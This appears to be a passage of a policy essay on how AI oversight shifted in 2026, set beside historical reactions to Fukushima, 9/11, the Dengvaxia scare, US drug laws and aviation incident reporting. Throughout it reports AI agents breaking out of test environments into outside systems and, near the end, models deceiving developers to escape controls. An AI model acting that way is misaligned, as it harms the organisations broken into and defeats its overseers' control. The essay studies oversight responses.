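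### What officials did next

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, citing rogue AI hackings (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026, quoting The Hill). Potential 2028 presidential candidates then rushed to release their own plans (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). One of them, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

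On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later, he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

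The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

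Pledges of this kind may still have some force. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, a leader of the task force, and other officials expect audits and reports made directly to boards to have serious consequences under securities law. A company could face lawsuits if it assured investors that its controls worked while its own auditor was reporting the opposite.

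The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

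The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage of development at which the most serious known failures occurred.

### What moved policy?

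The table sets each change beside the pressures that might have caused it.

| Change | Elections | Industry | New evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | None close | Large developers had already signed voluntary pledges | Surprising new abilities, but no disaster |
| US revocation, January 2025 | A new president took office that day | Some technology investors had campaigned against the order | None that models had become safer |
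| EU proposal to delay, November 2025 | None close | Company heads had asked for a pause | None that high-risk uses had become safer |
| US accord, September 2026 | Congressional elections five weeks away | Several AI company leaders wanted more oversight | Agents had broken into outside systems |
| EU requests, October 2026 | None close | Both companies had handed over some documents | The same break-ins |

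An election is clearly the best explanation for the revocation. The break-ins are the most plausible trigger for the accord, partly because of what the companies later promised. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies' new controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This fairly describes what had gone wrong over the summer. A government trying only to calm voters would have had little reason to be so specific.

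The coming elections may also have mattered, and the American record alone isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the incidents. The EU is a rough comparison because it faced the same incidents with no election near, and it also acted. But its enforcement powers had just taken effect, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Commission might have sent some of them even without the incidents.

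The average level of public concern explains little about the changes in policy, since it was the same when the government loosened its rules as when it tightened them. Voters may still have influenced policy in ways the average doesn't measure. Pew asks how people feel about AI, not whether it would change their vote, and a long-held worry can start to matter in elections once candidates take it up. The average also doesn't show that Republicans became less concerned after 2023, which made it easier for a Republican president to drop the earlier executive order.

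Rivalry with China can't explain the timing either, because Trump used it as an argument throughout. He said in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The rivalry helps explain why the accord is voluntary. Curi reports that the task force has instructions that innovation must not slow down and America must stay ahead. Others, including Representative Ro Khanna, drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. Khanna wanted an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

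Industry pressure is harder to judge. Companies usually lobby for fewer rules, but according to Cappelletti, Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord and called it only "a start". Even so, an accord of promises without penalties is close to what most companies would choose.

### Attention and the events that attract it

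In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and advocates notice a problem. A crisis then alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted in Cahn).

In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested part of Downs's account on the American government and found that reorganisation peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. The events of 2023 fit this pattern, since Biden's order and the Safety Institute came within months of the jump in concern. The events of 2025 fit less well, because the government cut back its oversight while concern was as high as before, and on Downs's account people should have lost interest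 first. Attention might have faded even though concern did not, but testing this would require counts of news stories, or polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem.

Downs expected the cycle when a problem hurts a minority, arises from something that benefits many other people, and is no longer dramatic. The break-ins meet the first two conditions, because they hurt a handful of organisations while millions of people benefit from AI. The third is less likely to be met, because companies keep releasing more capable systems. If attention to AI does decline, another incident could quickly revive it.

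Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied the aftermath of hurricanes, earthquakes and oil spills, used the term "focusing events" for sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. These events change policy mainly when organised groups have a proposal ready. His theory predicts a burst of activity soon after the summer's disclosures, led by people who already wanted stricter rules. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, and Sanders had already introduced a bill in June to tax the largest AI companies.

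The public learned of the break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them, whereas a hurricane is visible to everyone. An AI company can therefore have some control over whether a failure becomes a focusing event. If only the companies that disclose failures are investigated, policy will depend more on what companies disclose than on how dangerous the failures are.

Evidence can also have this effect even when there has been no accident. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

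### Long pauses and sudden jumps

The theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), helps explain why policy can change abruptly while opinion stays flat. A small circle of officials and firms usually controls a policy area and shares a favourable view of it. Everyone else is occupied with other issues, so rules barely change even as problems build up. Then a new view of the issue spreads, or campaigners find a more receptive court, committee or state government, and years' worth of change happens at once. In later work on the federal budget, Jones and Baumgartner found that annual changes in programme spending included far more tiny and huge ones than a bell curve would predict.

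Steady pressure can cause a sudden change in the rules. Suppose the strictness that the evidence warrants rises by one point a month, and a legislature acts only when its rules are 24 points behind. Nothing happens for two years, and then the rules tighten by 24 points at once. The legislature was too lax for the whole two years and right on the day it acted, though someone who saw only the rules might suspect a panic. With loss again measured as the square of the gap, its average loss is 24²/3, or 192. If it acted at 12 points, and so twice as often, the average would be 12²/3, or 48, which is a quarter as much.

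The size of a policy change is poor evidence of overreaction unless it is compared with how outdated the previous rules were.

The theory also predicts that policy will change most easily where the fewest people have to agree. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress passed neither a general AI safety law nor the moratorium on state laws. Once the federal government had withdrawn, campaigners for stricter rules could turn to the states, the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe. The theory's weakness is that it specifies the pattern of change much more than the timing, so almost any long quiet period followed by a jump would fit it.

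### Rules that tighten and then loosen

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a similar pattern in finance in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Securities reform, he notes, seems to pass only after major crashes, going back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. A crash makes millions of investors angry enough to overcome the industry's lobbyists. The investors later lose interest, but the firms still have a great deal at stake and keep lobbying. Coffee calls this rise and fall in regulation a "regulatory sine curve". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, and Coffee (2018) reports that American policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012.

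Coffee argues that a reform delayed until calm returns may never pass, because lobbyists win in calm times. This is his answer to critics who think governments write crisis laws too hastily. It also applies to Grady and Castro's advice in 2023 to hold off on rules for generative AI until the hysteria had passed.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that laws passed in response to crises are often poorly designed but hard to repeal, because the American system makes any change to the status quo difficult. The number of rules then grows with each crisis and never falls. *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (2013) also criticizes the cycle, objecting to fixed rules when economic conditions keep changing.

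The first American reversal on AI resembles Coffee's curve, with tightening in 2023 and loosening in 2025, but the causes were different. No crash preceded the executive order, and a change of president ended it before lobbyists had much time to weaken it. The reversal also doesn't count against Romano, whose argument is about laws that Congress must repeal. Europe is a better test because the AI Act is a law. So far the Commission has proposed postponing parts of it, not abolishing it, which is a smaller retreat than Coffee's theory would predict and a larger one than Romano's would.

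The accord should produce clearer evidence. If Coffee is right, the companies will let deadlines slip and narrow what their auditors may examine once the break-ins are out of the news, even if test environments are no more secure. If trust were well calibrated, controls would loosen only after tests had shown that agents stay inside the environments their developers put them in.

### Late correction or overreaction?

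Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill see the 2026 shift as overdue. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar says that no other industry sets its own safety commitments according to its own tolerance for risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

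The bill goes far beyond the accord. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval before releasing a system. Individuals who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

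Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the bill is an overreaction. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already do that, so by their own account the ban would cover existing products. Schlangen also objects that the bill penalizes capabilities rather than actual harm.

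The objection about existing products is strong because a ban on possessing any model with a precursor trait could reach well beyond the laboratories that build the newest ones, even though Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The objection about harm is weaker, since governments license nuclear reactors without waiting for an accident, and a rule that required proof of harm first would do little to prevent an irreversible failure.

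Members of the Trump administration were wary of much milder measures. Kupor thinks a fixed set of rules could soon become obsolete and have unintended consequences. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. His confidence was premature, because the companies had no deadlines on the day they signed, and nobody had yet audited anything under the accord.

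In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. He opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban in the United States alone would leave the country behind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Both men could think the bill would do too much and still believe, without contradiction, that the government acted too late.

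The US government's actions so far look more like a late correction than an overreaction. The break-ins gave it a specific reason to check more, and it responded with a modest request for audits that it cannot enforce. The charge of overreaction applies mainly to a bill that has not passed and is unlikely to.

Marcus prefers wording from the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let companies develop more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. Such a rule would allow oversight to loosen when the evidence improved, without another act of Congress. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the authority could tell a safe system from one that merely performed well in tests.

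## What sudden changes of trust cost with nuclear power, vaccines, air travel and medicines

To judge whether a restriction on AI was an overreaction, we need to know what would have happened without it, and researchers have barely begun to estimate this. They studied Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT, but only its effect on programmers. Other technologies have much longer records. After frightening events, people and governments gave up reactors, flights and vaccines, while official statistics continued to cover deaths, prices and journeys. Researchers can compare those statistics with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

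### Reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in Germany over the following weeks. The German government quickly took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and by the end of May it had decided to close those eight for good and the rest by 2022.

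Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that the closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths caused by air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

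Such estimates depend heavily on the model and the value assigned to each death. An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), put the cost at $12 billion a year.

The closures also removed the risk of an accident at those reactors. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. Suppose an accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. Closing ten reactors would then save an average of

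10/5,000 × €500 billion = €1 billion a year

That is a third of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. An accident would have to be at least three times as likely, or three times as expensive, for the closures to be worth their cost. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger to think the benefits exceeded the costs.

Some of these costs come from a policy older than the Fukushima accident, because the study compares the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors. A German government had agreed around 2000 to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s, and after Fukushima it returned to roughly the original plan.

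German opinion did not swing back either. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

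The first version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), also concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. In a research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought deaths from higher prices would probably exceed this total within four years if the results held for the whole country. They dropped the comparison from the abstract of the 2021 version.

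That comparison is a poor test of the shutdown, because turning off reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. A better test would compare the deaths from higher prices and extra air pollution with the deaths the shutdown prevented by making future accidents less likely.

The evacuation seems to have killed about nine times as many people as the radiation will. This doesn't prove that evacuating was a mistake, because the projection of 130 radiation deaths is for a population that had largely left the most contaminated areas, and officials had to decide before anyone knew how much radiation would escape.

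Japan's shutdown was easier to reverse than Germany's. Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and reactors could restart one at a time once they met its safety standards. The first restarted in 2015. Germany had written closing dates into law, and when Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government kept the last three reactors running for only three and a half months longer.

### Driving after 11 September

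After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer (2006) argued in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that some of these people drove instead and that this led to more road deaths.

Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each of the 12 months from October 2001 with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000, after adjusting for a slight rise earlier in 2001. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which meant about 1,595 more deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips. Driving and fatal crashes both returned to normal after a year.

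Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight is about as likely to kill a passenger as 12 miles of driving. By that figure, a 600-mile drive is 50 times as dangerous as a nonstop flight. In late 2001 nobody could rule out more attacks, but driving would have been safer only if there had been a great many.

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 critique of Gigerenzer's result by Su and four co-authors. They pointed out that he had not tested whether the increases were statistically significant. They also noted that Americans had driven about 2.9% more each year for decades, so the rise in late 2001 was not unusual. They found a significant rise in deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse.

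Gigerenzer and a co-author responded with data from every state. Monthly driving per person rose by 27 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 10 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose more in states where driving had increased more, but they did not rise more in states closer to New York, where people were under the most stress.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimates that travellers' response to the attacks caused 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps as many as 2,300 in total. The analysis allows for long-term trends, weather and road conditions.

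The attacks therefore probably led to more road deaths, but the number is uncertain. For the last three months of 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths, and the method of Blalock and colleagues gives about 980. Fear may not explain all of these deaths, because new security checks had also made flying slower.

Similar attacks in Europe had different effects. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards used trains less for two months, but they also drove less, and fewer people died on the roads. After the bombings in London in July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than expected. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists were hurt or killed than expected from earlier trends, a rise of 15%, while car casualties did not rise.

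The difference probably arose because most Americans who were afraid to fly had a car, while few Londoners could easily drive into the city centre. The London result is weaker evidence than the American one, since it comes from a single city over six months.

### The Dengvaxia scare

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Nearly 850,000 children received it. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had never had the disease. The government suspended the programme in December and banned the vaccine in 2019, according to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022).

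The dengue vaccine did increase the risk for children who had never had the disease. In trial data published in 2018, about 16 in 1,000 of these children were hospitalized with dengue within five years if vaccinated, compared with about 11 in 1,000 if not. Among children who had already had dengue, the vaccine reduced the rate from about 19 in 1,000 to about 4.

If a share p of children have never had dengue, vaccinating 1,000 children causes 5p hospital stays and prevents 15(1 − p), so the vaccine prevents more stays than it causes as long as p is below 75%. The share was probably below that, because the campaign targeted the regions with the most dengue. But parents usually did not know whether their child had already had dengue, and many would not accept harm to one child in order to protect others.

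It was therefore reasonable to stop giving Dengvaxia to children who hadn't been tested for past dengue infection. But the distrust spread to other vaccines. *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), describes a study led by Heidi Larson that compared a 2018 survey of 1,500 people with one from 2015.

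| Share who strongly agree that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The betting experiment on AI found the same pattern on a small scale. An AI system's mistakes in mathematics made people trust it less on trivia.

These figures overstate how many people turned against vaccines, because the fall includes people who went from strongly agreeing to agreeing. Two surveys three years apart also can't show that the scare caused the whole change. Confidence fell sharply in Indonesia over the same period, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*.

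Vaccination rates seem to have changed much less than opinion. *Bridging the Gap*, a study of Cambodia and the Philippines, found that the share of Filipino children who completed their tuberculosis, polio and diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccines had declined only slightly since 2017. *Behavioural and social drivers of routine childhood immunization* (Dalisay, Landicho and colleagues, 2025) reports that coverage had been well below the country's 95% target since 2014. Vaccines often ran out, and some families had trouble reaching a clinic.

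Reñosa and colleagues say that the fall in vaccination led to the measles and polio outbreaks of 2019. The scare probably made them worse, but measles outbreaks had begun in 2016, before Sanofi's announcement.

Other countries responded to the same announcement by updating their guidelines and labels. One difference in the Philippines was that a new government had replaced the one that introduced the vaccine, and some officials said the previous government's corruption had led to children's deaths. The public attorney's office set up its own team to perform autopsies on children. Fortune reports that the head of that office and the children's families then cited the results and blamed Dengvaxia in Facebook videos that got millions of views.

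Health officials struggled to respond. Reñosa and colleagues interviewed 19 policymakers, who recalled that legal investigations often prevented medical staff involved in the programme from speaking publicly. Many of the policymakers worked for the agencies under attack, so they had reason to blame others. If they are right about this, some of the people best able to explain the risk were kept from explaining it.

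Confidence had partly recovered by 2019, but the scare has not ended. *Latest science on Dengvaxia* (Lo, 2026) mentions new court cases. *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (Arab News, 2026) reports that people were still exploiting fear of vaccines in the Philippines in October 2026.

### Two drug laws that lasted

Public alarm can also lead to rules that save lives. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

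No law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", a word for a product containing alcohol, when it contained none. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and passed the bill in June 1938.

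The new law proved its value more than twenty years later. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. One of her concerns was nerve damage in adults. In late 1961 doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 babies in West Germany. The United States had more than three times as many people but only 17 known cases. This comparison exaggerates what the law achieved, because Germans could buy the drug for four years while Americans would have been able to buy it for about one, and because much depended on Kelsey's persistence. But even a small fraction of the German number would have meant hundreds of American children harmed. The law helped because it required evidence of safety in general,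 so Kelsey could block the drug before anyone knew its worst effect.

Most Americans learned in July 1962 how narrowly they had escaped thalidomide, and their alarm helped to pass a reform that October designed largely for other problems. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. Under the amendments Congress passed, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had failed to object in time. The rule on effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

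Critics argued that the 1962 rules kept useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16, and that patients had lost more by missing good drugs than they had gained by avoiding bad ones. Others pointed out that British patients got some heart drugs years before Americans did.

The amendments probably caused only part of this decline, which had begun before 1962. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the fall was smaller than in the United States. The number of new drugs is a poor measure of the loss to patients, since some drugs don't work. The FDA re-examined about 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found roughly 1,000 ineffective. Some had been on sale for more than twenty years without doctors and patients rejecting them.

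The delays still harmed patients, and the government later reduced them without dropping the requirement that drugs work. In 1992, thirty years after the amendments, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to one. In the same year, the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, provided that companies did further studies.

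No study of the drug laws has a counterfactual as detailed as the one for Germany's reactors. The evidence that the laws did more good than harm is therefore less precise, though the comparison with West Germany is hard to dismiss.

### What made reactions costly or useful

Much of the difference between costly and useful reactions comes from what people used instead:

extra harm = amount of use that moves × (harm per use of the substitute − harm per use of what people avoided)

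The harm from a loss of trust depends partly on what people use instead. Americans who drove long distances instead of flying took a much greater risk, and the coal plants that replaced German reactors were much more harmful than the reactors. Patients were safer without Massengill's elixir because they could take the same drug safely as tablets. A Filipino child who missed a measles vaccine had no substitute for it.

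Officials who want to restrict an AI system should therefore compare it with what people would use without it. Withdrawing a diagnostic tool that misses 5% of tumours harms patients if the hospital's doctors miss 8% without it, and helps them if the doctors miss 3%. The hospital can make this comparison without deciding whether AI is dangerous in general.

It also mattered whether a lasting rule let officials revise decisions as evidence changed. The 1938 law required evidence but did not ban any particular drug. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy. Germany's law, by contrast, closed reactors on fixed dates, however safe they turned out to be.

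Governments that had a plan ready acted faster, but not always well. Congress was already considering the American drug bills when the disasters happened, and officials were already drafting a law on waste sites before Love Canal. Years of debate gave Congress time to find problems in the drug bills. Germany also had a plan ready, but returning to it was costly. A prepared plan is more likely to help if the people who wrote it have considered what will replace the thing it restricts.

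These conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are only plausible guides. The evidence may also make caution look worse than it is, because researchers can count extra road deaths but can't observe the accidents that closing a reactor might have prevented.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI systems change much faster than reactors or medicines. Jarvis and colleagues could use years of data because a coal plant in 2019 worked much as it had in 2010. By the time researchers had collected as much data on an AI restriction, companies would have replaced both the restricted system and most of its substitutes several times. A study of that restriction might measure its cost accurately and still be a poor guide to the next one.

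It is also hard to find a reliable base rate, meaning how often a failure happens for a given amount of use. Nuclear engineers can divide accidents by reactor-years, and Waymo can divide crashes by miles. There is no agreed unit of use for AI agents that break into outside systems. A test session might last a minute or a week, and an agent with internet access has far more opportunities to do damage than one without.

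The most important difference is that AI could do far more harm than any of these technologies has done. Suppose a restriction costs €5 billion a year, about the middle of the range for Germany's closures. It would be worth the cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a €50 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. Nobody could detect so small a change in risk from records of past accidents. If the first such catastrophe were irreversible, lawmakers would have no chance to do what Congress did in 1938 and pass a better law afterwards.

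People can misuse this argument to justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Supporters of a restriction still need to give good reasons to think it would lower the risk. A ban in one country might move AI development to less careful companies abroad, much as Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with electricity from its neighbours.

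## Whether investigators, incident reports and outside evaluators steady trust

During the Dengvaxia scare, distrust spread from one vaccine to others, and legal investigations kept many of the people who understood the risk from explaining it. Aviation has institutions meant to prevent this. Independent investigators work out why crashes happen, and pilots report near misses to help prevent future crashes.

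An investigation can limit distrust to the part that failed. Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 scans for a hospital and misses an obvious tumour. Until someone knows why, the hospital has reason to doubt every reading. If an investigator traces the miss to images from one model of scanner, which produced 500 of the scans, doctors can recheck those 500 and keep using the tool for images from other models. If the investigator instead finds a fault that affects every scan, the hospital should stop using the tool.

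Near-miss reports address the opposite problem, the complacency that grows while nothing goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent causes a serious accident once in 100,000 tasks and has a near miss once in 1,000. A team that gives it 5,000 tasks a year should expect one accident in 20 years but five near misses every year. If an update doubles both rates, the team may notice ten near misses in a year, but it will probably still have had no accidents.

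### How aviation does it

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that investigators could criticise the regulator as freely as they criticise airlines. Nobody may use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can hear the facts its investigators collected. Manufacturers and airlines know the aircraft best, so they lend the board experts, but the board can also subpoena records.

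The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA pays for the reporting system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents.

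American airlines became much safer over the following decades, but engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from investigators and reports. There is better evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, far too large an increase to be explained by more mistakes alone.

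Incident reports do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB searched existing records and found that helicopters and airliners had come within about a nautical mile of each other there more than 15,000 times since October 2021, including 85 much closer calls. People had remained complacent despite these records. In March the board recommended closing one stretch of helicopter route while planes were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed within days. The investigation led to a restriction that fitted the danger, as the theory predicts.

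### Do investigations steady the public?

The evidence about public trust is weaker. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than 100 people died. Arnold Barnett and two colleagues studied travel bookings and found that many travellers avoided DC-10s at first, but that bookings were close to normal within about two months. The swing in trust was confined to that type of aircraft. The NTSB did not finish its report until November 1990, so the report can't have caused the recovery. Early statements about the failed engine may have helped bookings recover, or travellers may have stopped thinking about the crash.

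The NTSB also investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the human operator had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Someone who read the report could distinguish the software fault from the failure of supervision, and avoid attributing either to driverless cars in general.

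Polls can't show whether the NTSB's investigation of the fatal Uber self-driving crash in March 2018 steadied public trust. According to AAA, a motoring organisation, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the crash, and was 71% in January 2019. The NTSB published its conclusions that November, but AAA's later surveys are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they added an "unsure" answer.

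### Reporting laws for AI

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but they collect different information from the aviation system.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting system | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Safety problems and near misses | 10 days, to qualify for immunity |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers of the systems | Deaths, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or as little as 2 for the gravest cases |
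| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| California | All developers of frontier models, large or small | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI laws mostly require reports of harm that has already happened. California's definition of an incident includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 would probably not have qualified on that ground. The state's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody gets hurt, which is closer to a near miss. It bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, whereas a pilot's immunity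 protects the person who made the mistake.

British politicians have asked about a wider duty to report incidents. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposed asking companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour and circumvented safeguards. Such a duty would cover warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

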